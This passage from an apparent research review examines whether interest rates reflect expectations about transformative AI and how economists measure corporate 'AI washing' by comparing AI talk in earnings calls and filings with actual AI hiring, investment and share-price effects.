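The theory depends on real interest rates responding to growth expectations. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compared interest rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth from up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The relationship was statistically significant in nearly every version of the test, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. If the half-point response held for a jump from 2% to 30%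 growth, which is far larger than any in the data, rates would rise by about 15 points instead of 28.

Their evidence on extinction is more indirect. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more. The authors' 2023 post says that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but their paper from the same year reports mostly the opposite.

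Some readers objected that prices don't reflect a view about AI because traders haven't formed one. One commenter on the post doubted that bond traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind, and wrote that if "the cognition isn't there", the price carries no information. Another added that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, makes bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. Chow and colleagues had estimated that about $1 trillion was available to anyone who correctly bet on a three-percentage-point rise in rates, which gives traders a strong reason to consider the question. But a trader who expects extinction gains nothing from being right unless other investors come to agree beforehand, and betting against bonds for years is expensive if they don't.

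A deeper objection is that rapid growth might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly creates new goods that people badly want, for example, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to the rich, who will then keep saving. It also matters who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. Chow and colleagues had answered an early version of this objection by arguing that the newly rich would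 dominate the market and would not want to save. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and if Maresca is right, low rates are no evidence that investors doubt AI.

### Bond yields when new models appear

Since 2025, economists have studied how bond yields, the returns bonds offer at their current prices, change around the release of new AI models. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term American yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time with random dates from the same years.

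They also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast of AGI had moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the forecast moved earlier, but not around the other 13. For those 17, the chance of a fall this large at random dates was under 1%, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. A second method, which shifted the whole series of yields in time, put the chance at 3%.

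This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. Taken literally, a simple version of the same theory implies from the yields that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or almost 1.5 points for all 30. It would be odd for good news about AI to make investors that much gloomier about the economy. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's. Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, arguing that faster growth would make American government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth, if fully priced in, would lower yields by about 0.7 points. However, the price of insurance against an American default barely changed around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

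The pattern may not be about AI progress. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the analysis to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. Investors may think that closed models enrich a few companies while open ones lead many firms to borrow and invest. With so few releases, the yield changes could also be due to other news around the same dates.

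*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tests whether AI news explains the rise in real interest rates since 2020, which would support the original argument. It uses the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate rose by about one percentage point overall, but its changes in the three-day windows around 26 AI releases add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Something other than these releases must therefore explain the rise, although investors could have changed their minds about AI between releases. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

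### The market's belief and the speaker's honesty

Even if economists agreed on how to read interest rates, the rates would only reflect what investors as a group believe, weighted by their wealth. Low rates might show that most investors disagree with Altman when he says that AGI will probably arrive before 2029, but they wouldn't show whether he is lying, has talked himself into the forecast, or knows something that investors don't. A sceptic whose forecast matches the market's may likewise be repeating whatever an audience will pay for. Bond prices could at best help to estimate the date that the published evidence supports, and bias is only one possible reason for a speaker's forecast to differ from that date.

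Researchers would need to see a speaker's own finances to test that person with this argument. Someone who sincerely expects explosive growth or extinction within a few years should at least avoid long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues give the example of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds. The bet is decent evidence that he was sincere, but profiting from it wouldn't show that he was right about AI. In 2022, for example, the 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points, enough to cut the price of a typical long-term inflation-linked bond fund by roughly 40%. Chow and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

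## Measuring AI hype in earnings calls and company filings

Few forecasters disclose what they own, but companies listed on American stock exchanges must report regularly on their business. Their reports and conference calls show how managers, many of whom own shares in the company, describe the company's use of AI. Researchers use these texts to measure how much a company says about its AI work, called "AI talk". They compare this with how much AI work the company does, called "AI walk", judged by its staff, patents or spending. "AI washing" is when a company's talk overstates the AI work it does.

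Most listed companies hold a quarterly earnings call, in which managers present prepared remarks about the company's results and then take questions from analysts. Calls have no standard format, so managers can choose how much to say about AI. Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) follow stricter rules. A 10-K is an annual report that describes the company's business and its most significant risks, a 10-Q is a shorter quarterly report, and an 8-K announces a particular event, such as new earnings figures. False statements in filings can lead to fines and lawsuits. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) explains that companies can decide whether to disclose their AI projects, so a company whose filings never mention AI may still use it heavily.

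### Counting mentions

The simplest measure of hype is the number of companies that mention AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 10-Ks for terms such as "machine learning" and found AI in 13% of filings for 2020 and 51% for 2024. Among filings that mentioned AI, the average number of AI sentences rose from about five to about nine. Together these figures imply that the average across all filings rose about sevenfold.

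The search rarely picked up irrelevant text; of the 385 matches the researchers checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. But many mentions of AI are warnings rather than boasts, so treating every mention as hype would overstate companies' enthusiasm. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in the section on risks but not in the section describing their business. A bank that warns about criminals using AI to impersonate its customers counts the same as a bank that calls itself an AI leader. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk also rose from 4% to 43% in four years, while the share that mentioned it in the business section rose from 12% to nearly 25%.

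Counts from calls and filings are also hard to compare. Boyuan Li's *AI Washing* (2025) found that the share of American public companies mentioning AI on their earnings calls rose from almost none in 2016 to about 20% by mid-2024. The share for 10-Ks is much higher, at 51%, even though managers have more freedom to promote their companies on calls. However, the call figure covers a single quarter, while the 10-K figure covers a full year and includes risk warnings. A fair comparison would apply the same search terms to the same companies in the same year and leave out the risk section.

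### Reports of actual use

Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, measured how much of the extra text describes AI that companies actually use. The study covers 33,064 filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point in those years. A keyword search found 26,279 passages mentioning AI, each made up of a sentence and its immediate neighbours, and a language model sorted them into categories.

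A passage counted as a report of actual use only if it named an AI technology and an application, and made clear that the company itself already used the technology. A statement that the company uses machine learning to route customer requests would qualify, but a plan to build such a system or a mere announcement of an AI product would not.

The table shows the number of passages of each kind per 100 filings, calculated from Karasan's totals and percentages.

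| Kind of passage | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3-fold |
| Plans | 2.1 | 11.1 | 5.4-fold |
| Pilots and trials | 0.2 | 0.0 | None |
| General or uncertain | 19.5 | 149.4 | 7.7-fold |
| All AI passages | 29.3 | 185.4 | 6.3-fold |

Reports of actual use more than tripled, but the total number of AI passages grew about twice as fast, so the share describing actual use fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Karasan calls this dilution, as opposed to displacement, in which the number of reports of actual use falls as general talk about AI replaces them. Displacement would be a more worrying sign of AI washing, but the totals show no evidence of it.

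Companies also wrote more about AI before they reported using it more. In 2023, the first full year after the launch of ChatGPT, AI passages per filing rose by 61% while reports of use stayed flat. Those reports almost tripled in 2024 and rose by more than half in 2025. Some companies may have talked about AI first and adopted it a year later, but Karasan's annual totals can't confirm this because they don't follow individual companies.

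The large growth in general passages isn't all hype either, because the category includes standard risk warnings, remarks about the market and passages too vague to classify. Warnings may account for much of the growth, since Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that they rose steeply. Separating warnings from promotional statements would make Karasan's measure much more useful for detecting AI washing.

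### Correcting the language model's mistakes

The model labelled 3,049 passages as actual use, but it made many mistakes. To correct the total, Karasan compared its labels with human labels for 1,000 passages. The first 200 came from an early trial, and the other 800 were a random sample from 150 groups of passages. The corrected share is:

corrected share = (M + A + Σ (human label − model label) / π) / N

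M is the model's count of 3,049, and N is the total number of passages, 26,279. Each label is 1 for actual use and 0 for anything else. A is the human count minus the model's count for the first 200 passages, which are unweighted because they represent no other passages. The sum covers the other 800, where π is each passage's chance of being sampled. If the auditor checked one in every 65 passages in a group and found one report of use that the model had missed, the group probably contains about 65 such mistakes, so the formula adds 65 to the count.

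Judging by the audit, the model wrongly labelled about 590 passages as actual use and missed about 1,886 that did describe it. Correcting for these errors gives 3,049 − 590 + 1,886 = 4,345 passages, which raises the share describing actual use from 11.6% to 16.5% across the whole period. Without the correction, companies' talk about AI would have looked emptier than it was. The downward trend doesn't depend on the correction, because the share also falls by about half under the model's original labels.

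The correction has two weaknesses. First, Karasan's auditor checked only 350 of the 22,703 passages that the model labeled as showing no actual use, so each mistake found there counts as about 65. Roughly 20 to 30 audited passages therefore account for most of the 1,886 missed reports, which helps explain why the 95% confidence interval for the corrected share runs from 14% to 19%. Second, an AI-assisted review changed labels on 68 of the first 200 passages, so the human check wasn't fully independent of AI.

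### Research talk and buzzwords

A company can mention AI often without saying anything specific about it. Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, a staff paper from the Federal Reserve Board, tries to separate technical discussion from buzzwords. Its AIR Index (from "AI R&D") measures how closely managers' remarks on earnings calls resemble recent research:

AIR Index = average, over all responses in a call, of cosine similarity (response, research papers)

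Soto uses a language model to turn each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the abstracts of the most-cited computer science papers of the previous three years, and averages the abstracts' lists. Each response's score is its cosine similarity to this average. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. An executive who explains how the company trains a model on its own film archive will score higher than one who promises an "AI-powered future". Soto separately counts the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" to measure buzzword use.

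Across 4,589 firms, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index preceded about one percentage point of extra growth in capital spending, beginning the next quarter and lasting about a year. With the number of buzzwords held constant, the extra spending was associated with technical discussion rather than mere mentions of AI. The same pattern held before 2016, long before ChatGPT. Soto found no effect on employment or productivity, even three years later.

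The index still measures only how managers talk, so it is a better guide to which companies discuss AI research than to which ones use AI. A chief executive could raise the score by adopting the vocabulary of AI research without changing anything in the company. A haulage firm that cuts its fuel bill with AI route planning but describes it as "better routes" would score low. Some of the highest-scoring remarks in the paper come from Nvidia and the software firm C3, which sell AI technology.

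### Does spending follow talk?

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis at first suspected that companies' talk about AI was empty. In *AI Hype or Reality?*, Bass, Dueholm and colleagues (2024) found that talk about AI had risen sharply on earnings calls, but capital and research spending had not risen similarly. That had changed by 2025. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) report that the growth in public companies' capital and research spending came entirely from the largest firms that spoke positively about AI. Aakash Kalyani, who worked on both studies, told Allwork.Space (*AI May Be Erasing the Value of Its Own Productivity Gains*, 2026) that he trusts what people do rather than what they say.

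This is strong evidence that the largest companies meant what they said, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. A few technology giants building data centres can account for the growth in total spending, even if thousands of smaller firms only talk about AI. Total spending also includes a lot that is unrelated to AI.

A study of disclosures summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2024) likewise found that companies that disclosed AI work went on to have faster growth in sales, jobs and capital investment. But companies that were larger, younger or more highly valued were more likely to disclose AI work, and they might have grown faster without mentioning AI. Researchers need to compare each company with its own past to find out whether talk itself predicts action.

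### AI talk and AI walk

Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, made this comparison. The project's full draft, from July 2025, and a later conference poster measure AI talk differently. The formulas and results below come from the draft unless otherwise noted.

Li first trained a language model on each year's earnings calls to find the 100 terms closest in meaning to "AI", so that terms such as "generative AI" could enter the list when executives began to use them. ChatGPT then answered eight questions about each passage containing these terms, including whether the company was investing in AI and whether it was relying on outside firms. Li kept passages about current, in-house AI investment that required skilled staff, and calculated:

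AI talk = 100 × Σ (term's similarity to "AI" × number of times it occurs) / total words in the presentation

AI walk = 100 × AI-related positions / positions with a job description in the previous quarter

If a term with a similarity of 0.8 appears three times in a 5,000-word presentation, the presentation's AI talk is 0.048. This would put it near the top 5% of the sample, because in most quarters companies said nothing that passed Li's filter. The job data come from employees' online résumés. A company with eight AI positions among 2,000 has an AI walk of 0.4, which is about average.

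The sample covers 721 companies from 2016 to mid-2024. Li left out the technology industry, companies with fewer than 100 employees in the data, and companies that never discussed AI. The remaining companies mostly buy or build AI to improve some other business, so the results don't directly apply to firms that sell AI, let alone to frontier AI companies.

Li checked the measures against patents. A rise of one standard deviation in AI walk preceded roughly a quarter more AI patents, and those patents were worth more and attracted more citations. A similar rise in AI talk preceded about 3% fewer patents. This supports AI walk as a measure of in-house development, but an insurer that buys an excellent AI system may have neither AI specialists nor patents.

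Companies that talked more about AI tended to employ more AI staff up to two years later, but this relationship disappeared within individual companies over time. For example, if a supermarket chain always talks more about AI than a small furniture maker and also employs more AI specialists, their calls can help an investor judge which of the two does more AI work. But if the supermarket doubles its AI talk one year, Li's results give the investor no reason to expect it to hire more specialists than usual.

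The within-company estimates are close to zero and fairly precise. Li's figures imply that, in any one of the following eight quarters, a rise of one standard deviation in talk went with at most about two extra AI positions per 10,000. However, errors in measuring talk could hide a real effect. Random errors largely average out over many quarters, so they do little harm to comparisons between companies, but they matter much more when comparing a company's talk from one quarter to the next.

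Measurement error can't easily explain why the result changed over time. Before 2019, a company that started talking more about AI tended to employ more AI staff later, and the relationship was statistically detectable in six of the eight quarters after the increase. After 2019, it was not detectable in any of the eight. Errors could account for this change only if they had become much larger.

Li's *AI Washing* poster covers the same 721 companies but defines AI talk as plans for in-house AI instead of current work. Again, talk didn't predict later AI staffing within a company, and the gap emerged after 2019. The poster also counts 246 incidents between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company announced AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. These were most common in manufacturing and among smaller companies. The poster doesn't report how many companies followed through on their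 plans, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

The results based on plans are more relevant to forecasting because plans are at least about the future. But the two definitions may overlap. The July draft's filter keeps only current work, yet Li justifies its two-year window by noting that most AI talk concerns plans for the next one or two years. Li also links AI talk to share prices, executive pay and share sales, which could motivate exaggeration.

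### Companies that understate their AI work

Some companies have reasons to say less about AI than they could. A detailed description of a successful system may help competitors copy it. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, calls understatement "AI hushing" and measures it on the same scale as AI washing:

rank gap = decile for AI disclosure − decile for AI staff

Each year Ju ranks a company against its closest competitors on both measures, from 1 for the lowest tenth to 10 for the highest. The disclosure rank uses only text about past or current AI investment. The staff rank uses the share of employees whose LinkedIn profiles list AI skills. A company ranked 9 for disclosure and 4 for staff has a gap of +5, which suggests exaggeration. A negative gap suggests understatement.

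Lawsuits over alleged AI washing were unusually common among the companies with the largest positive gaps, so the measure seems to detect exaggeration. But it can't detect hype that all companies share, because the ranks would stay the same if every company doubled its AI talk without hiring anybody.

The average gap is hard to interpret because ranks only compare companies with each other. It is −0.93 for 10-Ks and +0.54 for earnings calls, but an average other than zero can arise simply from ties or from which companies remain in the sample. The figures therefore may not mean that companies understate their AI activity in filings and overstate it on calls. The median is zero for both. Ju also removes companies that neither mention AI nor employ AI staff. Their words match their actions, so leaving them out makes mismatches look more common than they are.

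Ju tested whether pressure from competitors leads companies to overstate or understate their AI work. Pressure was high if rivals selling similar products had spent much more on research than the company. The effect could have gone either way, because a company that is falling behind may want to look modern, while one with a valuable system may want to hide it. Ju found that pressure increased both AI staffing and AI disclosure, but increased disclosure more. A rise of one standard deviation in pressure moved the gap between disclosure and staffing about 0.8 ranks towards overstatement, a fairly small shift.

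Companies that exaggerate might also choose fields with fierce rivals, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Ju used state tax credits that encourage rivals elsewhere to do more research but don't directly affect the company's own research. The added competition also led companies to overstate their AI work. According to a later abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race*, the effect vanished among companies for which disclosing secrets would be especially damaging. So fear of helping rivals can cancel out the urge to exaggerate, but neither version of the paper shows that competition makes companies understate their AI work on average.

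### A Chinese measure that includes slides

Text measures can miss exaggeration in charts and presentations. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, therefore had an AI model that can read images examine the annual reports and investor slides of about 2,300 Chinese companies. It gave each document an exaggeration score between 0 and 1. A chart with specific performance figures that matched the text scored close to 0, while a stock picture beside grand claims scored close to 1. On 500 documents, the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human judgements. The full measure is:

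AI washing risk score = keyword density × (1 + exaggeration)

Because the formula multiplies the two parts, an honest company can score as high as a dishonest one. A company with a keyword density of 3 and no exaggeration scores 3, as does one with a density of 1.5 and the highest possible exaggeration. The exaggeration score would be more informative on its own.

Wen and Guo measured action by combining the quality of a company's patents, its investment in software and data, and the share of its payroll that goes to technical researchers. The patent and payroll figures cover all kinds of research, so a company developing new batteries could score highly without using much AI. As in Li's study, a company's talk about AI did not predict its own later action. The gap between talk and action was wider among companies that had trouble raising money.

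Wen and Guo labelled a company as AI washing if its talk about AI was in the top 30% of its industry and its action over the next year was in the bottom half. Both conditions held for 12.4% of their observations. If talk and action were unrelated, 15% (30% × 50%) would meet both conditions by chance, so the 12.4% figure isn't an estimate of how many companies set out to mislead investors.

### How a false gap can arise

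All the comparisons of talk with action depend on data that could create a gap where none exists. In Li's data, résumés from recent years are more likely to lack job descriptions, so the data on AI staff get worse at about the time the gap opens. Li divides by the number of positions that have descriptions, which solves the problem if descriptions are missing at random. But if AI specialists are less likely than other staff to describe their jobs, perhaps because their employers demand secrecy, the measure of AI walk will still be too low.

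Self-reported skills cause the opposite error. Many people have a reason to add AI to their LinkedIn profiles, which would make their employers appear to do more AI work than they do. Ju points out that inflated profiles make overstatement by companies harder to find, so they can't explain why pressure from rivals seems to increase it.

For recent years, the most serious problem with measures based on staff is probably that companies can buy AI from other companies. Since 2022 a company has been able to use powerful models by paying for a subscription, without hiring any AI specialists. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on an AI service that handles half its claims, and employs two people to manage it. Its business has changed profoundly, but a measure based on staff would hardly register the change. Li's filter is meant to remove passages about outsourced AI, so the comparison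 is fair only if ChatGPT identifies those passages reliably. Li checked the measures against patents, but that check can't show whether ChatGPT does so. Data on what companies pay AI suppliers would help, but few companies publish it.

Companies can mention AI more often because vocabulary has changed, even if their use of it hasn't. A retailer that forecast demand with "predictive analytics" in 2018 may call the same software "AI" in 2024. Karasan tested whether new terms explained the falling share of actual use by removing words such as "generative AI" from the search. The share still fell by 12.4 percentage points, almost the same drop as before. This check can't detect AI work that companies described in 2018 with words missing from the list. Li's yearly lists follow the language of the calls more closely, but they could miscount an engineer who joined in 2018 and never updated an online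 profile.

Companies may also credit AI with decisions that had other causes. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Daily Upside (*With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame*) that chief executives like AI washing because it makes them sound innovative, and that companies often blame AI for cuts they made for financial reasons. A company that wrongly blames AI for lay-offs exaggerates its use of AI, but it may do so to avoid criticism rather than to excite investors.

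### How much of this text is about the future?

Few of the passages about AI in company filings are forecasts. In Karasan's figures for 2023–2025, about 13% of these passages describe current use, 6% describe plans, and 81% are general or uncertain. If a company overstates its current use of AI, that is at most indirect evidence that its managers' forecasts are biased, because the claim is about the present.

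Earnings calls contain many more statements about the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 calls by 5,198 companies from 2000 to 2025. It used a language model to classify every sentence about productivity by whether it involved AI and whether it described the past, present or future. By the end of 2025, about 15% of these sentences involved AI. Around 95% of the AI sentences were about future gains, compared with about three-quarters of the others. Executives also expected or reported rising productivity in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the rest.

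The other sentences are a useful baseline, because executives tend to be optimistic about productivity whether or not AI is involved. The 20-point difference in tone is a rough measure of their extra optimism about AI. But the baseline includes calls since 2000, and almost all the AI sentences come from 2023 or later, so a better comparison would use calls from the same quarters. The extra optimism could also be justified. Allwork.Space cites an earlier St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% by late 2024.

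Sentences about AI were overwhelmingly about the future in both 2023 and 2025. If the gains promised in 2023 had arrived by 2025, one might expect more executives to describe them as achieved. This pattern resembles a forecast date that keeps moving later, but it doesn't prove that dates are slipping, because companies make new promises every year as new tools appear and more companies become interested in AI. Most of these sentences are also too vague to score, such as "AI will make our teams more efficient," which has no date or number.

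Researchers could search the same calls for the few statements that have both. If a manager said in 2024 that AI would save the company $100 million by the end of 2026, and it saved $60 million, the signed error would be +$40 million, meaning the forecast was too fast. Comparing such errors with the same manager's errors about savings from new factories or suppliers would show whether the optimism was specific to AI. The search should include managers who promised too little, since a company may prefer a low forecast if it fears that rivals will copy it or that people will be angry about job losses.

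## Whether AI claims rise when companies gain from a higher share price or raise money

If investors pay more for shares in companies that talk about AI, managers have a reason to exaggerate. To test whether they do, researchers first have to measure how much AI talk raises the share price, then check whether companies talk about AI more when a high price would especially benefit the managers or the company. Private companies have no daily share price, but researchers can check whether their leaders predict faster AI progress while the company is raising money.

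### How investors reward AI talk

Researchers measure the reward as an abnormal return. Over a few days they add up the daily differences between the share and the market:

abnormal return = Σ (share's daily return − market's daily return)

Over longer periods, researchers usually compare the return from holding a company's shares for the whole period with the return from holding the market. If $100 in a company grows to $115 in a year while $100 in the market grows to $108, the company's abnormal return is 7%.

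Li calculated both kinds of return for the 721 American companies whose AI talk and AI staff the last section described. The results in the conference poster and the July 2025 draft match for the first three days but differ for the following year. The table shows the abnormal return associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in talk or walk.

| | Poster | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI talk | Plans for in-house AI | Current in-house AI work |
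| AI talk, first three days | +0.2% | +0.25% |
| AI talk, about a year | −1.9% | +1.4%, or −1.2% if the company then had no AI staff |
| AI walk, first three days | No effect | No clear effect |
| AI walk, about a year | +9.3% | +25.2% |

One standard deviation of AI talk is only about three mentions of AI in a 5,000-word presentation. For a company worth $2 billion, those mentions were associated with a gain of $4–5 million over three days. One standard deviation of AI walk is about 120 extra AI jobs in a company with 10,000 staff, so the larger reward for walk costs much more to earn.

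A company shouldn't expect to gain 25% by hiring AI specialists, though, because few companies ever change their AI staffing by a whole standard deviation. In Li's data, each company's usual level and industry trends explain about 93% of the variation in AI staffing, so a typical change within a company is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. That would go with a gain of about 6%. The companies that hired AI staff may also have been about to grow anyway.

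The two versions may disagree about the year after the call because they measure different kinds of talk. Investors can be disappointed when a plan comes to nothing, which is less likely when a company describes work its staff are already doing. The draft's timing is also puzzling because it pairs each return with AI talk from the previous quarter. If that label is correct, the 0.25% gain followed the talk by about three months and wasn't an immediate reaction.

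### Does the price fall back?

A share price gain that later disappears is better evidence of exaggeration than one that lasts, because it suggests that investors overpaid. Wen and Guo report this pattern among Chinese companies. A rise of one standard deviation in their AI washing risk score went with a 1.3% abnormal return around earnings announcements, about five times the American figure. Over 180 days, the same rise in the score went with returns 7.4 percentage points lower for companies they labelled as AI washing than for the others.

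The direction of the Chinese results is more believable than their size, because the paper describes its time windows inconsistently. It gives the short window as three days, but also as three days on either side of the announcement, which would make seven. Elsewhere it counts from the day the media or regulators first exposed a company, in which case a fall in the share price could be a reaction to the scandal.

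*Speculation in the Age of AI* (2025), a conference paper that compares what companies say about AI on earnings calls with their actual AI efforts, also finds a reversal, but a slower one. Shares of companies that exaggerated their AI work were overpriced for three quarters and lost the gain over the next seven. The fall was larger where institutions such as pension funds owned fewer of the shares. Ju tested an investment strategy that bought the companies that understated their AI work most and bet against those that overstated it most, and it earned abnormal returns over the following one to two years. Some of that profit may have come from the first group rising rather than the second falling.

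Some of the apparent punishment may come from the way researchers identify empty talk. Li's draft treats talk as empty if the company had no AI staff in any of the next four quarters, and Wen and Guo also look four quarters ahead. Suppose a retailer honestly announces an AI team in January, then loses its main supplier in March. It cancels the team and its shares fall 30%. The data would show empty talk followed by a fall in the share price, although the loss of the supplier caused both the cancellation and the fall. Measuring returns only after the four quarters end would avoid this problem. The poster's fall of 1.9% doesn't depend on later hiring, so it is better evidence of a reversal.

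Older data suggest that investors can tell concrete AI plans from hype. In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues read the business descriptions in American companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018 and sorted mentions of AI by hand. About 60% described concrete plans to use AI. Companies that introduced such plans became more valuable relative to their assets, and later spent more on research and filed more patents. Vague or irrelevant mentions had no effect. Companies lost value if they offered no concrete plans while their competitors did.

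Both findings may be right. Basnet and colleagues' data end in 2018, and before 2019 companies that began to talk more about AI tended to hire more AI staff afterwards, so concrete plans were a useful signal for investors at the time. That signal seems to have weakened since, and some investors may have been slow to notice.

Specialist investors seem to have noticed sooner. Li examined 98 funds that invest in AI companies and found that a rise of one standard deviation in AI walk was associated with about 0.28 more of these funds holding the company's shares. The same rise in talk was associated with only 0.05 more, and the effect disappeared if the company had no AI staff over the next year. In China, Wen and Guo found that institutions that trade frequently bought into companies with high AI washing risk scores, while long-term institutions reduced their holdings in companies that talked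 about AI without investing in it. If this is right, companies benefit from exaggeration mainly because of short-term traders, and only until those traders sell.

### Allbirds

On 15 April 2026, Allbirds, a shoe company known for its wool trainers, announced that it would become a provider of AI computing. Wahba (2026), in *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, notes that it had no history in that business. The shares had closed at $2.49 the day before. On the morning of the announcement, RTTNews reported a price of $13.62, a rise of 447%, and by the afternoon the gain had reached about 600%. Almost all of this was an abnormal return, meaning a return that ordinary market movements can't explain.

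The company had also arranged $50 million of convertible financing, which an investor can exchange for shares, and planned to spend it on AI chips, according to Reuters' *Allbirds shares jump over 400% on plans to pivot to AI* (2026). A higher share price can let a company issue far fewer shares for the same money, which leaves existing owners with a larger part of the company. Converted at the market price, the $50 million would have bought about 20 million shares at $2.49 but only 3.7 million at $13.62. The real terms may have been less favorable to existing owners, and Quartz (2026) reported that the deal still needed shareholders' approval at a meeting planned for 18 May.

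By June the company had a new chief executive, another new name and twice as much financing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* that the company had $100 million but no customers or data centres yet.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot*, treats the surge as a sign of how common AI washing has become. That seems slightly unfair to Allbirds, which announced a plan for an AI business and didn't claim to have one already. The plan could fail and still have been honest. The announcement also included the sale of the struggling shoe business, which may have pleased investors regardless of the AI plan. The case became famous because the shares rose sixfold or more. Small companies whose AI announcements investors ignored get little attention, so this case shows how large the reward can be but not how large it usually is.

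### Chief executives with the most to gain

If managers exaggerate because they gain from a higher share price, those who gain most should exaggerate most. Finance researchers measure this incentive by how many dollars a chief executive gains when the share price rises by 1%. A chief executive with $50 million in company shares gains $500,000, while one with $1 million gains $10,000.

Li compared companies whose chief executives were in the top fifth on this measure with those whose chief executives were in the bottom fifth, before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The launch made investors much keener on AI, and these chief executives had no control over its timing. The table gives the difference-in-differences results in standard deviations.

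| Extra change in the top fifth | Without controls for company finances | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI talk | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| AI walk | 0.070 | 0.035 |

With controls, AI is mentioned about three more times in a 5,000-word presentation, an increase equal to five times the sample average. AI staffing rises by about four jobs per 10,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without controls, the increase in AI staff was small but statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly in the year before the launch, and the gap widened clearly from the second quarter after it.

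The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast between talk and staffing, because talk is much easier to change. Relative to the normal variation within a company, the extra talk was about one standard deviation and the extra staff roughly 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, which is still a large difference. That difference could also come from a few companies that talked about AI constantly, since most calls contained no talk that met the study's conditions. The share of companies in each group that started talking about AI would help settle this.

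The incentive measure also ignores when the chief executive can sell. Suppose a chief executive with $50 million in shares adds three mentions of AI to a call, and the shares rise by 0.2%, a gain of $100,000. If the poster is right and the shares are 1.9% behind the market a year later, a chief executive who has to hold them that long ends up $950,000 worse off. So only those who can sell soon, or who don't foresee the reversal, have a financial reason to exaggerate. Researchers could sharpen the test by checking whether mentions of AI rise just before a large block of the chief executive's shares vests, because companies usually fix vesting dates years in advance.

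Selection could also explain the result. Some chief executives own a lot of shares because they founded the company or chose not to sell, and they may be unusually enthusiastic about new technology. If so, they would have talked more about ChatGPT even if their wealth had been in bonds. Companies could also now buy AI services instead of hiring specialists, so a flat number of AI staff doesn't prove that they did nothing with AI.

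Wen and Guo offer evidence that sincere enthusiasm for AI in particular does not explain AI washing. They checked what Chinese companies wrote between 2017 and 2021 about two earlier fashions, blockchain and the metaverse. The companies they label as AI washing had also written more about those topics than others in their industries, without building related businesses. These companies seem to follow whatever excites investors. Their managers could still have believed in each technology in turn, but then at least some of them would probably have invested in it.

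Companies that talked a lot about AI but invested little before 2022 moved further in that direction after ChatGPT's launch. Relative to other companies, their talk rose by 0.385 standard deviations and their investment fell by 0.215. Companies picked for extreme values usually drift back towards the average, so this widening gap is harder to attribute to chance.

### AI talk before a share sale

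A company that is about to sell new shares has an even clearer incentive, because it profits from a high price on the day of the sale even if the price later falls. Li's poster reports a test based on seasoned equity offerings, in which already-listed companies sell new shares. On earnings calls within a week of an upcoming offering, companies sharply increased their AI talk, while AI walk didn't rise. Investors rewarded this talk roughly seven times more than in other periods.

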